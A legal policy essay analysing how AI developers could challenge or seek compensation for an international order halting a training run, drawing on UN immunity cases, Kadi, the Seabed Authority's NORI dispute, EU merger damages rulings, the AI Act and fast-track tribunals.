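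A halted developer with a data centre in Texas could easily show harm in the United States, but it would have difficulty suing because ordering a halt is regulation, not commerce. US law has another exception for damage to property inside the country, but it doesn't cover discretionary decisions. A similar rule protects the NRC from negligence claims. The developer might be able to sue over an unpaid bill for rented chips, but probably not over the halt order.

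The UN has wider immunity under a separate convention. In 2010, sewage from a UN peacekeeping base contaminated a river in Haiti and started a cholera epidemic that killed thousands. The convention requires the UN to provide a way to settle private claims, but the UN refused to consider the victims' claims because they would involve reviewing political and policy matters. The victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to meet this requirement. A federal appeals court ruled against them in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), holding that the immunity did not depend on meeting it. The UN later apologised and announced a fund for Haiti, but governments contributed only a small part of what the UN had asked for.

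A court that would not lift immunity over thousands of deaths is unlikely to lift it because a company's chips sat idle for a month. A treaty clause that only told the halting body to "provide appropriate means" of settling disputes could be equally ineffective. The drafters could instead make immunity conditional on the body setting up a working tribunal, so that national courts could hear claims if it did not. When an organisation invokes immunity, the European Court of Human Rights already considers whether claimants have a reasonable alternative, though it has been much more protective of the UN's immunity.

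### Kadi and the review of implementing measures

A court that cannot review an international body's decision may still review the local measure that carries it out. In 2001, a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. Every UN member had to freeze his assets, and the EU did so by regulation. Kadi received no evidence and no hearing, and could not challenge the committee in any court.

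In September 2008, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the regulation as it applied to Kadi. It held that the EU had to respect fundamental rights even when carrying out a UN decision, and that Kadi had been unable to defend himself or obtain effective review. The court did not claim any power over the Security Council. It left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure.

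The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the UN's reasons and kept him on its list, so he sued again. In July 2013 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU needed adequate factual support for at least one of the reasons to keep him on the list, and that it had produced no evidence for the allegations. By then the UN had removed Kadi from its own list, where he had been for about 11 years.

A European developer could use the same method against a ministry's order to stop a training run. The court would only have to decide whether the ministry had given reasons and could support them, not whether the halting body had acted lawfully. The ministry might have no evidence to show, because the halting body could have kept the test results secret to protect another company or to avoid spreading a dangerous technique. A treaty would need to let judges see such material in private. Otherwise, a host state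 might have to let a dangerous run resume because it could not produce the evidence for stopping it.

Kadi's case took years, and a three-month grace period would outlast a 30-day halt, so an annulment would probably come too late to shorten the halt. It would be more useful to the developer as a basis for damages, as the *Biblis* ruling might have been for RWE. It could also pressure the halting body to improve its procedure. After the first *Kadi* judgment and similar criticism elsewhere, the Security Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from its sanctions list.

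Good international review can make national judges more willing to defer. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights considered Ireland's seizure of an aircraft that a Turkish airline had leased from a Yugoslav owner. Ireland had seized it under an EU regulation implementing UN sanctions. The court held that Ireland remained responsible for the seizure, but presumed that it had respected the airline's rights, because Ireland had no discretion and the EU protected rights in an equivalent way. The MIRI draft offers developers no independent review, so a host state could hardly rely on that presumption.

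### A binding order and a recommendation

Suppose the halting body orders a pause under an AI treaty that binds the host state, and the ministry stops a foreign developer's run the same day. The host state can make a good argument from *Electrabel* if the developer's home state has also joined the AI treaty. Otherwise the argument is much weaker, because the developer keeps its rights under the older investment treaty.

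The defence would also cover only what the order required, not the host state's own mistakes in enforcing it. A state would find it harder to rely on the defence if it could have vetoed the order, as the United States and China could under the MIRI draft. Hungary had no veto over the Commission.

If the international body only recommends a halt, the decision to halt is the host state's own. The state could still cite the body's evidence to help show that the halt was not arbitrary, as Uruguay cited the World Health Organization's evidence on tobacco. That evidence would help less if a minister had promised the developer in writing that it could finish the run. *Micula* suggests that the state might then have to pay even if its decision was reasonable.

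Governments would therefore have a reason to insist on a binding order before acting. That could delay an urgent halt, and it would move responsibility from a state that the developer can sue to a body that the developer usually cannot sue. If states want binding orders, they could make the halting body liable by treaty, as they did for the International Seabed Authority and the EU's institutions.

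## The International Seabed Authority's power to suspend mining

The International Seabed Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining on the seabed outside national waters. It gives private companies contracts to explore and can order them to stop, and the companies can bring claims against it before an international court. It is the closest existing parallel to a body that could halt an AI training run and be sued by the developer.

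The International Seabed Authority gets its powers from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (Centre for International Law, *1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea*) and from a 1994 agreement that rewrote parts of the mining rules. The Convention treats the minerals of the international seabed as the common heritage of humankind, so no state or company can claim them in the ground. A company that wants to explore needs a contract with the Authority and a member state to sponsor it. *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (Center for Biological Diversity, 2026) counts 31 exploration contracts with 21 contractors. Most of the contractors are looking for polymetallic nodules, small lumps rich in metals such as nickel and cobalt. No company has mined the international seabed commercially, and in July 2026 the Authority delayed the rules for doing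 so, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

### Emergency orders and ordinary penalties

Under Article 162 of the Convention, the Authority's 36-member Council can order a contractor to suspend or adjust its operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. Under Article 165, a commission of experts can recommend such an order, and the Council must take up the recommendation as a priority. The Authority's exploration regulations also allow the Secretary-General to take temporary measures for up to 90 days before the Council acts.

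The mining company's contract already binds it to the Authority's decisions, so the sponsoring state does not have to reissue an emergency order as its own, though it must still make sure the company follows the rules. Most AI proposals instead rely on the host state to pass the order on, which takes time and creates the disputes over responsibility that Hungary and Romania faced.

Annex III, Article 18 of the Convention separates emergencies from punishments:

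| | Ordinary suspension or termination | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Serious, persistent and wilful violations despite warnings, or defiance of a final ruling | Preventing serious harm to the marine environment |
| Must the contractor be at fault? | Yes | No |
| When it takes effect | After the contractor has had a reasonable opportunity to exhaust its judicial remedies | At once |

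The Authority can fine contractors for lesser violations, but it must also wait for the courts before enforcing those fines. An appeal therefore has nearly the same effect as suspending a penalty, but it does not suspend measures to prevent harm.

An AI treaty could adopt this division quite easily. A halting body could stop a run at once if tests showed that the model had a dangerous ability, but would have to wait for a ruling before punishing a developer that filed its reports late. Non-emergency suspensions would work badly, because a developer could often finish its run before exhausting its remedies. A fine would work better for most procedural breaches, since the body can still collect it after the run ends.

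The division also gives officials a reason to call every problem an emergency. A contractor could argue that the Council had misused its power, but no court has decided how serious the threatened harm must be. An AI treaty could reduce this risk by listing the test results or events that justify an immediate halt.

As adopted in 1982, the Convention let an emergency order bind a contractor for at most 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. The 1994 agreement replaced the voting rules that contained this limit and, perhaps by accident, set no new one. The MIRI draft also sets no such limit on its pauses. Copying the 1982 rule exactly would give one government too much power, because a developer's home government could end any halt after 30 days by objecting to its extension.

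The Council appears never to have issued an emergency order. This is weak evidence of how well the power would work, because exploration disturbs much less seabed than mining would. The nearest precedent is from late 2023, when the Secretary-General used the temporary power to protect a contractor from interference by Greenpeace activists who had boarded its survey ship.

### What the Seabed Disputes Chamber can decide

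The Authority has immunity in national courts, but Article 187 of the Convention lets a contractor sue it in the Seabed Disputes Chamber over their contract or over acts that harm the contractor's legitimate interests. The Chamber consists of 11 judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg. Member states can also sue there, as can a sponsored company if the Authority refuses it a contract. The sponsoring state receives notice of its contractor's case and may take part, but the contractor does not need its permission to sue.

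If the dispute is only about what the contract means, either side can usually take it to commercial arbitration. The arbitrators must refer any question about the Convention to the Chamber. A similar split could let commercial arbitrators decide claims over an AI developer's rent and repair bills while a specialised court interpreted the treaty.

Under Article 189, the judges have no jurisdiction over the Authority's use of its discretionary powers, and "in no case" may they substitute their discretion for the Authority's. They also cannot strike down its regulations. They can decide whether the Authority misapplied a regulation to one contractor, exceeded its jurisdiction, misused its power or broke its obligations, and they can award damages.

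The text alone doesn't make clear where discretion ends, and the Chamber had no occasion to rule on the question until 2026. In a dispute over an emergency order, the Authority would argue that judging the danger is the clearest example of discretion. The contractor would answer that the Council can act only to prevent serious harm, so an order without evidence of such harm exceeds the Council's jurisdiction. Both readings are reasonable. An AI treaty that copied Article 189 would need to state that the court may check whether the evidence meets a minimum standard.

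### The first lawsuit against the Authority

In April 2025, President Trump told US agencies to help companies mine in international waters under American law. The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian firm, then sought permission to mine through its US subsidiary, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes. Another TMC subsidiary, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), had held an exploration contract with the Authority since 2011, with sponsorship from the Pacific state of Nauru (now Naoero). The Authority's Council asked its expert commission to find out whether any contractors were breaking their obligations by acting outside the Convention.

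The Chamber's order of 18 July 2026, published as ITLOS's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), describes what happened next. In March the Authority told NORI that the commission had identified it as needing attention for "possible non-compliance". It asked NORI three questions, including whether it had shared exploration data with anyone outside its contract, and set a deadline of 31 May. On 21 April NORI asked for the factual and legal basis of the inquiry. The commission's chair replied in May that the commission was not in session and that she could not answer for it. On 5 June NORI and a sister company sponsored by Tonga filed the first lawsuits ever brought before the Chamber.

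NORI asked the judges to suspend the inquiry as a provisional measure, a temporary order that protects the parties' rights until the final judgment. The Authority said that nothing had happened yet except a private request for information, and that deciding whether to ask questions was "by its very essence, a discretionary power".

The judges unanimously let the inquiry continue but ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its procedure and questions, and give NORI a reasonable time to answer. They held that Article 189 did not prevent the order, because the Authority has no discretion over whether to observe due process. In *Before Exploitation Begins*, Hong (2026) sees the order as preserving the Authority's supervision while adding safeguards. If a developer challenged an AI halt under the same rules, the judges might make the halting body disclose its evidence and hold a hearing,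 but would probably leave the run stopped in the meantime.

The order also suggests how a developer should argue its case. The Authority argued that NORI faced no irreparable harm because it could lose only revenue, which money can replace. The judges accepted NORI's claim because it concerned the chance to be heard before the Authority decided, which later payment cannot ordinarily restore. A developer that complained only about its idle chips might therefore fail to get provisional measures, because chip rent is easy to calculate. It would have a stronger case if it showed that it had never seen the test results.

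The ruling came 43 days after NORI filed, which is fast for an international court, but a 30-day halt would have ended by then. In a longer halt, a developer with 100,000 idle chips would lose $13 million a day, or about $560 million over the 43 days it waited for a temporary order, and a judgment would take longer.

The Chamber's president can act sooner. On 29 June, 24 days after the filing, he called on both sides to avoid anything that might make a later order ineffective. This nearly backfired on NORI, whose contract was due to expire on 22 July. The Authority read his call so broadly that its commission stopped considering NORI's application for an extension. The commission resumed a week later, partly because NORI clearly wanted it to. The Council then extended the contract for five years, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

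A judge who told both sides of an AI dispute to preserve the situation could cause the same confusion. The developer might think it could use its chips for other work, while the halting body might think the whole cluster had to stay untouched. The judge would need to say which machines and files the instruction covered.

### Liability for actual damage

Annex III, Article 22 makes the Authority liable for damage from wrongful acts in the exercise of its powers. The amount is the actual damage, less any part the contractor helped to cause. A contractor owes compensation for its own wrongful acts on the same terms. Unlike the OPCW, the Authority is also expressly liable when its staff break confidentiality. That liability would be valuable to an AI developer with secret training methods.

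The rule would compensate a wrongful halt but not a mistaken one. A halt that lasted too long would be harder to classify, because the Convention sets no review date to help show when continuing it became wrongful.

No court has decided what "actual" damage includes either. The term excludes punitive awards and would almost certainly cover wasted rent and wages. A contractor could argue that it also covers lost profits. NORI's lawsuit will not settle this, because it seeks declarations, orders and legal costs, not damages. The Chamber could not have awarded damages earlier, because NORI and its sister company brought the first lawsuits before it.

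A contractor might also struggle to collect compensation. Under the Convention, member states are not liable for the Authority's debts, and a claim for $392.4 million, the figure in the example of 100,000 idle chips, would be many times the Authority's annual budget. An AI halting body with the same liability would need a fund, insurance or a right to call on its members for money.

### The sponsoring state and the 2011 opinion

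In 2010, Nauru was planning to sponsor NORI but feared that an accident could cost more than it could pay. The Council asked the Chamber for advice, and the judges answered about nine months later in ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011).

The opinion makes the sponsor liable for damage from its contractor's work only if the sponsor failed in its own duties and that failure caused the damage. The sponsor must use due diligence, which means passing suitable laws and enforcing them. It also has some direct duties, such as applying a precautionary approach and requiring environmental impact assessments. Poor states generally have the same duties as rich ones, because companies might otherwise look for the sponsor with the weakest rules.

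If a contractor causes great damage and goes bankrupt, but its sponsor did everything the Convention required, the sponsor owes nothing and the victims go unpaid. The judges recognised this gap and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund.

The opinion concerns damage that a contractor does to others, whereas a halted developer would be claiming for damage to itself. But the same reasoning would leave a similar gap. After a mistaken halt, neither the halting body nor a careful host state would have breached a duty, so neither would pay. A trust fund could fill this gap too, although victims of pollution have a stronger moral claim to compensation than a company that knew about the risk of a halt when it started training.

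The opinion also requires sponsors to make sure that contractors provide financial guarantees in case of an emergency order, to pay for measures that protect the sea. An AI treaty could instead use such guarantees to make developers prove, before a large run, that they could survive a pause of perhaps 60 days. Officials might then be less afraid that an urgent order would bankrupt a developer.

### When a state stays outside

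The United States never joined the Convention. It relies instead on a 1980 statute under which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) can license seabed mining in international waters (JD Supra, *Deep sea mining in 2026*, 2026). NOAA has certified the exploration application from TMC's US subsidiary. In November the company expected a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026).

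The Authority cannot suspend an American licence. It can put pressure on TMC through its contracts with TMC's other subsidiaries, but in July it extended the contract of one of them, NORI, while the inquiry was unfinished. TMC could therefore keep its rights under the international system while asking the United States for permission to mine outside it. The Authority had a fair reason to keep the extension and the inquiry separate, since refusing the extension over an unproven suspicion would have been the kind of unfairness that NORI alleged.

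Opponents of the American licence have to use American law. In September, two conservation groups sued NOAA, claiming it had withheld documents that the 1980 statute requires it to make public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). People worried about a training run in a state outside an AI treaty would likewise depend on the rights that state's law gave them.

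Mathlouthi (2026), in *The plume carries no flag*, argues that a state that stays outside the shared system still has some obligations. Customary international law requires the United States to prevent pollution, exercise due diligence and assess environmental impacts beforehand, and sediment clouds from mining will spread beyond the licensed area. On this view, leaving the system makes the licensing state more responsible, because it alone approved the mining. The argument is persuasive on pollution, where custom is fairly well developed, but an injured state would still need a court whose jurisdiction the United States accepts. There is much less settled customary law on AI.

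Members can sometimes put pressure on a company that works outside the system. Article 139 makes states responsible for ensuring that their own nationals follow the mining rules, which gives other members grounds to press Canada, a party to the Convention, over TMC. An AI treaty could require its members to control their companies' foreign subsidiaries in the same way. It would need this rule because a developer can move a halted project far more easily than a miner can. The developer could copy its checkpoint to a data centre in a non-member state and resume training there, so a halt order would have to cover every copy.

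### Contracts, nodules and unfinished models

NORI could sue because it had a contract with the Authority. Developers under the MIRI draft would have no such contract, so a treaty would have to give them standing to sue, either expressly or through a permit for each large run. A permit could also list the grounds for a halt and the steps for ending one. The Chamber stressed that a contractor has no independent title to the seabed's resources and may do only what the Convention, the Authority's rules and its contract allow. An AI developer, however, usually owns its chips and its model before any international body becomes involved, so it might be reluctant to accept that it can train only with permission.

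Mining can also tolerate delay much better than AI training can. Nodules take millions of years to form, so a contractor that wins after three years can return to the same deposit, whereas a half-trained model would be worthless by then. The Authority works at the slower pace of its industry. When NORI sent its questions on 21 April, the commission was not due to meet until 29 June. If a developer had to wait the same 69 days for an answer about lifting a halt, 100,000 idle chips would cost it about $900 million. A body that halts training runs would need people authorised to lift a halt on any day of the year.

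A minor Authority rule on contract extensions might be more useful to developers than the right to sue. NORI pointed out that the rules treat a contract as continuing until the Council is able to decide whether to extend it. An AI treaty that controlled chips through expiring licences could use the same rule for routine renewals, so that a late decision did not accidentally shut down a cluster. The body would still need a separate power to refuse renewal at once if a run looked dangerous, and it would have to give its reasons.

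## When the European Commission wrongly blocks a merger

The International Seabed Authority's liability clause is still untested, but European Union law has a similar clause and many judgments on it. The most useful ones for AI concern mergers that the European Commission unlawfully prohibited. As with an AI halt, officials had to act on a forecast of harm, and the project could be abandoned before a court ruled. Schneider Electric and the parcel company UPS each proved that the Commission had broken the law and claimed about €1.7 billion, but Schneider received only €50,000 and UPS received nothing.

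### Annulment and damages

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company has about two months to ask the EU's courts to annul a Commission decision. The judges can cancel a prohibition but cannot approve the merger, so the Commission has to examine it again under current market conditions. Under Article 340, a company can claim compensation for damage caused by an EU institution. Unlike E.ON and EnBW in Germany, it does not have to challenge the decision first.

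Both actions start in the General Court, which was called the Court of First Instance until 2009. The loser can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. An appeal does not normally suspend the General Court's judgment, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Termination of the UPS-TNT merger agreement* (2023). Under the same rules, a developer that got a halt order annulled could therefore usually resume training while the international body appealed.

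A company can always challenge a decision addressed to it. Anyone else generally has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually. *Proceedings of the Court of First Instance in 2002*, by Vesterdorf, then the court's president, explains what "directly" means. If an EU institution orders a member state to act and leaves it no choice, the order directly concerns the people it affects. If the state has a choice, they have to challenge the state's own act. An AI treaty could borrow this rule to give developers standing to challenge the halting body's orders, even though those orders would go to the host state. A developer's customer would probably fail to show individual concern, because many other users would be in the same position.

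Damages require more than an unlawful decision. The General Court of the European Union's *United Parcel Service v Commission* (2022) lists three conditions, all of which a claim must meet. The institution must have committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, the claimant must have suffered actual damage, and the breach must have directly caused that damage. A claim over a mistakenly halted training run would fail the first condition, since the order was lawful when made.

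A breach is sufficiently serious if the institution manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits of its discretion. The judges consider how complicated the situation was, how clear the rule was, and how much choice it left to officials. They also ask whether an authority using ordinary care would have made the same error.

### Schneider and Legrand

In February 2001, the French electrical companies Schneider and Legrand notified the Commission that Schneider planned to buy Legrand. EU rules let a buyer complete a public share offer before approval if it did not use the votes attached to the shares. Schneider did so and owned 98.7% of Legrand by August. On 10 October the Commission prohibited the merger, and in January 2002 it ordered Schneider to sell Legrand.

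Schneider sued in December 2001 and asked for the fast-track procedure, which had existed for less than a year. The court refused because the application and its annexes were too long. Schneider submitted a shorter version in April, and the court granted the request in May. The court ruled on 22 October 2002, 313 days after Schneider sued and less than six months after it granted the fast-track request.

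In *Schneider Electric SA v Commission of the European Communities* (2002), the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's decision to block a merger. The court found the Commission's economic analysis inadequate for every country except France. It agreed that the merger would harm competition in France, but annulled the decision for France as well because a flaw in the statement of objections, the document in which the Commission sets out its case before deciding, had left Schneider unable to answer one of the objections.

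The Commission believed that Legrand's strength in products such as sockets and switches would reinforce Schneider's position with wholesalers of switchboard parts, but its statement of objections did not make this clear. Schneider offered to sell businesses where the two companies overlapped, and the Commission rejected the offer because it would not solve the wholesaler problem. Schneider had attended a hearing, but it could not have prepared a defence or a remedy for an objection the Commission had not clearly stated. An AI developer would be in the same position if the halting body objected to its model's hacking abilities, examined the fix, and then kept the run stopped because of an undisclosed concern about biological weapons.

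After the annulment, the Commission reopened its review and told Schneider that the merger was still likely to harm competition in France. Schneider had already agreed in July to sell Legrand to the investors Wendel and KKR. It could have cancelled the sale until 5 December by paying €180 million, but let it go through on 10 December. B2 (2007), a Brussels news site, reports that Schneider bought Legrand for €5.4 billion and sold it for €3.6 billion.

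### From €1.7 billion to €50,000

Schneider claimed about €1.7 billion in October 2003. The Court of First Instance ruled in July 2007 that denying Schneider its right to defend itself was a sufficiently serious breach. But the judges would not assume that the Commission would have approved the merger if it had stated its objection properly, so they rejected most of the claimed loss and accepted only two parts of it.

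The first was the cost of taking part in the reopened review. The second was a discount Schneider had given Wendel and KKR in return for delaying the sale until December, so that Schneider could wait for the court's ruling. The judges awarded only two-thirds of the discount because Schneider knowingly took a risk by buying the shares before the Commission had decided. Rodriguez (2007), in *Schneider Electric Damages Judgment*, thought the ruling was groundbreaking but unlikely to lead to a large number of claims.

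The Commission appealed, and in July 2009 the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission did not have to compensate Schneider for the discount. *The Court sets aside the judgment of the Court of First Instance* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2009) explains that Schneider could have cancelled the sale after winning the annulment, so its decision to go ahead was the direct cause of the loss. The €180 million cancellation fee did not change this, because Schneider had agreed to it in the contract.

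The Court's view of Schneider's choice is harsh. After the annulment, Schneider had 44 days to cancel its sale of Legrand, and the Commission was warning that it might prohibit the merger again. Schneider could pay €180 million to keep a company it might still have to sell, or complete the sale at a loss. The Court's best answer is that the Commission had extended the deadline for selling Legrand to February 2003, so no order compelled Schneider to complete the sale in December.

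Schneider could still recover only its costs from the reopened review. In *European Commission v Schneider Electric SA* (2010), the Court of Justice of the European Union set these at €50,000, about €3 for every €100,000 claimed. It made the order eight years and eight months after the Commission prohibited the merger.

### UPS and TNT

In March 2012, the American company UPS agreed to buy its Dutch competitor TNT Express. On 30 January 2013, the Commission prohibited the deal, finding that it would significantly reduce competition for express parcels in 15 member states. UPS sued in April and asked the court to fast-track the case, but the court refused.

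The Commission's evidence included an econometric model, a statistical calculation of how the merger would affect prices. The Commission discussed early versions with UPS, then changed the model and finished it on 21 November 2012 without showing UPS the final version. That version used one measure of market concentration to estimate the past effect on prices and a different measure to predict the future effect. UPS learned of the changes only in 2016, after the court had questioned the Commission.

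The General Court annulled the prohibition on 7 March 2017, almost four years after UPS filed its case. The Commission appealed and lost in January 2019. According to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU court confirms the need for transparency and full disclosure* (2019), UPS only had to show "even a slight chance" that it could have defended itself better, not that the decision would have been different.

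The Commission had argued that it lacked time, because in its last two months it had to study UPS's 346-page reply to the objections, consult the member states and write a 450-page decision. But the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) held that it had to reconcile speed with the right to a defence. The Commission could have sent UPS the model with a short deadline for comments. The same reasoning would apply to a halting body that changed how it scored a safety test after showing the developer the first results, since it could send the new scores in minutes.

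By the time of the annulment, UPS could no longer buy TNT. FedEx had announced its own offer in April 2015, and the Commission had approved it in January 2016.

### Why UPS received nothing

UPS claimed €1.742 billion in damages from the Commission in December 2017. The General Court agreed in February 2022 that withholding the final econometric model from UPS was a sufficiently serious breach, but found that the breach had not caused any of the loss.

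| Part of the claim, after tax | Amount | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Savings UPS expected from the merger | €1,638 million | UPS had abandoned the deal, and had not shown that the hidden model decided the outcome |
| Termination fee paid to TNT | €131 million | UPS had accepted this risk in its contract with TNT |
| Legal fees in the FedEx review | €2.4 million | UPS had chosen to take part |
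| Transaction costs it avoided | −€29 million | Deduction made by UPS itself |

The Commission had told UPS on 11 January 2013 that it intended to prohibit the merger. UPS announced three days later that it was giving up, 16 days before the formal decision. It never made another offer, although its contract gave it an option to extend the first one, subject to approval by the Dutch financial regulator. The court found that this broke the causal link between the Commission's error and the lost savings.

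UPS also argued that it had at least lost a chance of completing the merger. This might have been a better claim, because a court can value a lost chance without finding that the merger would certainly have gone ahead. But UPS raised it only in answer to the court's questions, which was too late. A halted AI developer would be wise to include this claim from the start. For example, if it had a 40% chance of finishing the model, it could claim 40% of the expected profit.

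In *United Parcel Service v Commission* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed UPS's appeal, almost 11 years after the prohibition, but clarified that a loss arising from a contract can still be recoverable. The claim for the termination fee failed because UPS and TNT had used the fee to divide the specific risk that the Commission would refuse approval. A developer might therefore recover ordinary rent for idle chips, but probably not a penalty it had agreed to pay a customer if regulators halted training.

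*The General Court dismisses two actions for damages* (General Court of the European Union, 2022) reports that the airline group ASL Aviation, a third party, also lost a claim over the prohibition.

### Room for error, and the companies' objection

The EU's judges award damages only for conduct that is clearly unlawful, seriously harmful and without an objective excuse. They want to protect individuals from unlawful conduct without paralysing the institutions. If the Commission had to pay for every legal error, including those that time pressure could explain, it might be afraid to prohibit harmful mergers.

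That reasoning protects the Commission much more when it makes a difficult judgement than when it skips a required procedure. The Commission has wide discretion in assessing a market, but little or none about whether to disclose its objections. The General Court therefore treated the Commission's failure to show UPS the model as serious, but refused damages for the model's alleged technical faults. A body that halts AI training runs would probably be excused for choosing a debatable safety test, but not for concealing the result.

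It is hard for a company to show both that the Commission made a serious error and that the error caused its loss. Procedural errors count as serious, but it is hard to prove that they changed the outcome. A bad forecast is much more likely to have caused the loss, but judges often excuse it. UPS proved a serious error but not that it caused the loss, and White & Case's *Is the standard of claiming damages from the EU insurmountable?* asks whether any company could prove both. Schneider did, but only for the money it spent arguing with the Commission a second time.

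UPS complained that the courts were unsuited to reviewing mergers, because the annulment came after FedEx had bought TNT. UPS said it could not realistically have made a new offer while the Commission was defending the prohibition. The General Court replied that UPS could have claimed damages without waiting for an annulment, and that only the member states could change the system of remedies.

Neither reply addresses the delay. An earlier damages claim would have faced the same problem with causation and could not have saved the deal. But UPS weakened its case by announcing that it was giving up more than two years before FedEx made an offer. If it had kept its bid open and lost TNT to FedEx while the court deliberated, the General Court would have found it harder to blame UPS for the loss.

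A halted developer might find it easier to prove causation than either company did. A merger needs approval before it can go ahead, so annulling a prohibition returns the parties to the start of the review. A training run that needed no permit could continue once the halt order was annulled. However, if a proper hearing would have led to the same halt, the developer could recover only for the days the hearing would have taken.

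### Interim relief and the test of urgency

A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, but Article 278 of the treaty lets the court suspend it while the case is pending. The president of the court normally decides, and can order a short suspension before the Commission has replied. The applicant must show an arguable case and urgency, meaning that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. The president also weighs that harm against the public interest in keeping the decision in force.

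Financial loss usually fails this test unless the company might go out of business before the judgment or permanently lose an important position in its market. The judges also consider the resources of the group that owns the company. A developer backed by a large technology company would therefore struggle to show urgency even while losing $13 million a day, whereas an independent start-up might be able to.

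This rule looks rather unfair after *Schneider* and *UPS*. The president can refuse to suspend a decision because money could repair the harm, and years later another panel can refuse the money because the company's own choices broke the causal link. For AI halts, an interim judge could consider how likely the developer is to recover damages in practice. The judge could still refuse to let a dangerous run continue, since the public interest could outweigh even a bankruptcy, and could instead order a fairer procedure, as the Seabed Disputes Chamber did for NORI, or a decision within a week on whether to continue the halt.

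Companies have tended to prefer the fast track when they can get it. Vesterdorf reports that the court granted 14 of 25 requests in 2002, 13 of them in merger cases, and decided the cases within eight months, one of them in less than two. Applications for interim relief fell from 37 to 25 the same year, which Vesterdorf attributes partly to the new procedure.

### What the Commission can do under the AI Act

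The Commission's existing powers over AI models could lead to the same two court actions. Under the EU's AI Act, it supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and it has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. Article 93 allows it to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Systemic risks are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health or security.

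The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on restriction and withdrawal does not repeat this condition, so it falls only under the general requirement that the request be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would argue that the most drastic measure should need evidence at least as strong, and the EU's principle of proportionality would support this.

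None of these powers expressly lets the Commission stop a training run. They mainly concern models on the EU market, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches that market. A Commission order would therefore resemble the June 2026 letter to Anthropic more than a halt order under the MIRI draft.

The procedure is considerably better than the one Anthropic faced. Article 94 applies the safeguards of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. The Commission must give exact grounds and tell the provider what remedies it has. It must normally give the provider at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

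Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. If the provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

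The Commission might argue that a "request" is not a decision open to challenge. EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects, as Vesterdorf explains, and a letter giving a provisional view does not qualify. But the courts look at the substance of an act, so they would very probably treat a request backed by a fine of billions of euros as binding, though probably not an invitation to a dialogue.

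A provider could then seek annulment, ask for the fast track and apply for interim relief. Its best argument for damages would be that the Commission had withheld its test results or wrongly claimed urgency to skip the hearing. A claim that the Commission had misjudged the model's danger would be harder to win, because the judges allow the Commission some room for error in such assessments.

*UPS* also gives the provider a reason to delay cooperating. If the provider withdrew its model when the Commission first raised a concern, the court could say that its own decision had caused the loss. Waiting for a formal request would protect the claim, but would leave a possibly dangerous model available for at least another two weeks in an ordinary case. The Commission could remove this incentive by agreeing in writing that a voluntary withdrawal during the dialogue would not count against a later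 claim.

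## Tribunals built to decide within hours or weeks

Schneider's fast-track ruling took ten months and UPS's annulment almost four years, but a large training run may last only about three months. Some tribunals work much faster. Olympic athletes can get a ruling in about a day, a state whose ship is under arrest abroad in weeks, and companies in contract disputes in weeks or months. None of these tribunals has to judge the danger of an unfinished AI model, so an AI treaty could not simply copy their deadlines.

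### Olympic panels

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) has set up a temporary division at every Olympic Games since 1996 to decide disputes that arise during the Games or in the ten days before the opening ceremony. Under the division's rules, a panel must decide within 24 hours of receiving an application, though the division's president can extend the deadline in exceptional cases.

CAS publishes a list of arbitrators before the Games, and they must be present and available at any time. The president, rather than the parties, picks three of them, or sometimes one, as soon as an application arrives. The hearing follows at very short notice, usually by video, and both sides bring all their evidence and witnesses to it. The panel can skip the hearing if the written submissions are enough, and it can announce its decision before giving reasons.

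Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics* explains that urgent rulings should ideally fit the competition schedule. An athlete who wins their case can then still compete.

The panels have full power to establish the facts, so they can do more than look for obvious errors. They can usually do this in a day because most disputes are about how written rules apply to one athlete or team. If a case is too complicated, the panel can decide part of it, send the rest to CAS's regular procedure and order temporary relief in the meantime.

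An application does not suspend the decision being challenged, but an athlete can ask for a stay. The panel then weighs irreparable harm, the athlete's chance of winning and the interests of others, which are much the same factors the EU's judges consider for interim relief.

### Ships released against a bond

The law of the sea tribunal in Hamburg, whose seabed chamber heard NORI's case, also has a fast procedure for releasing detained ships. A coastal state that detains a foreign ship over fishing or pollution offences must release it promptly once someone posts a reasonable bond. If the coastal state refuses, the state whose flag the ship flies can apply to the tribunal ten days after the detention, without first going to the local courts.

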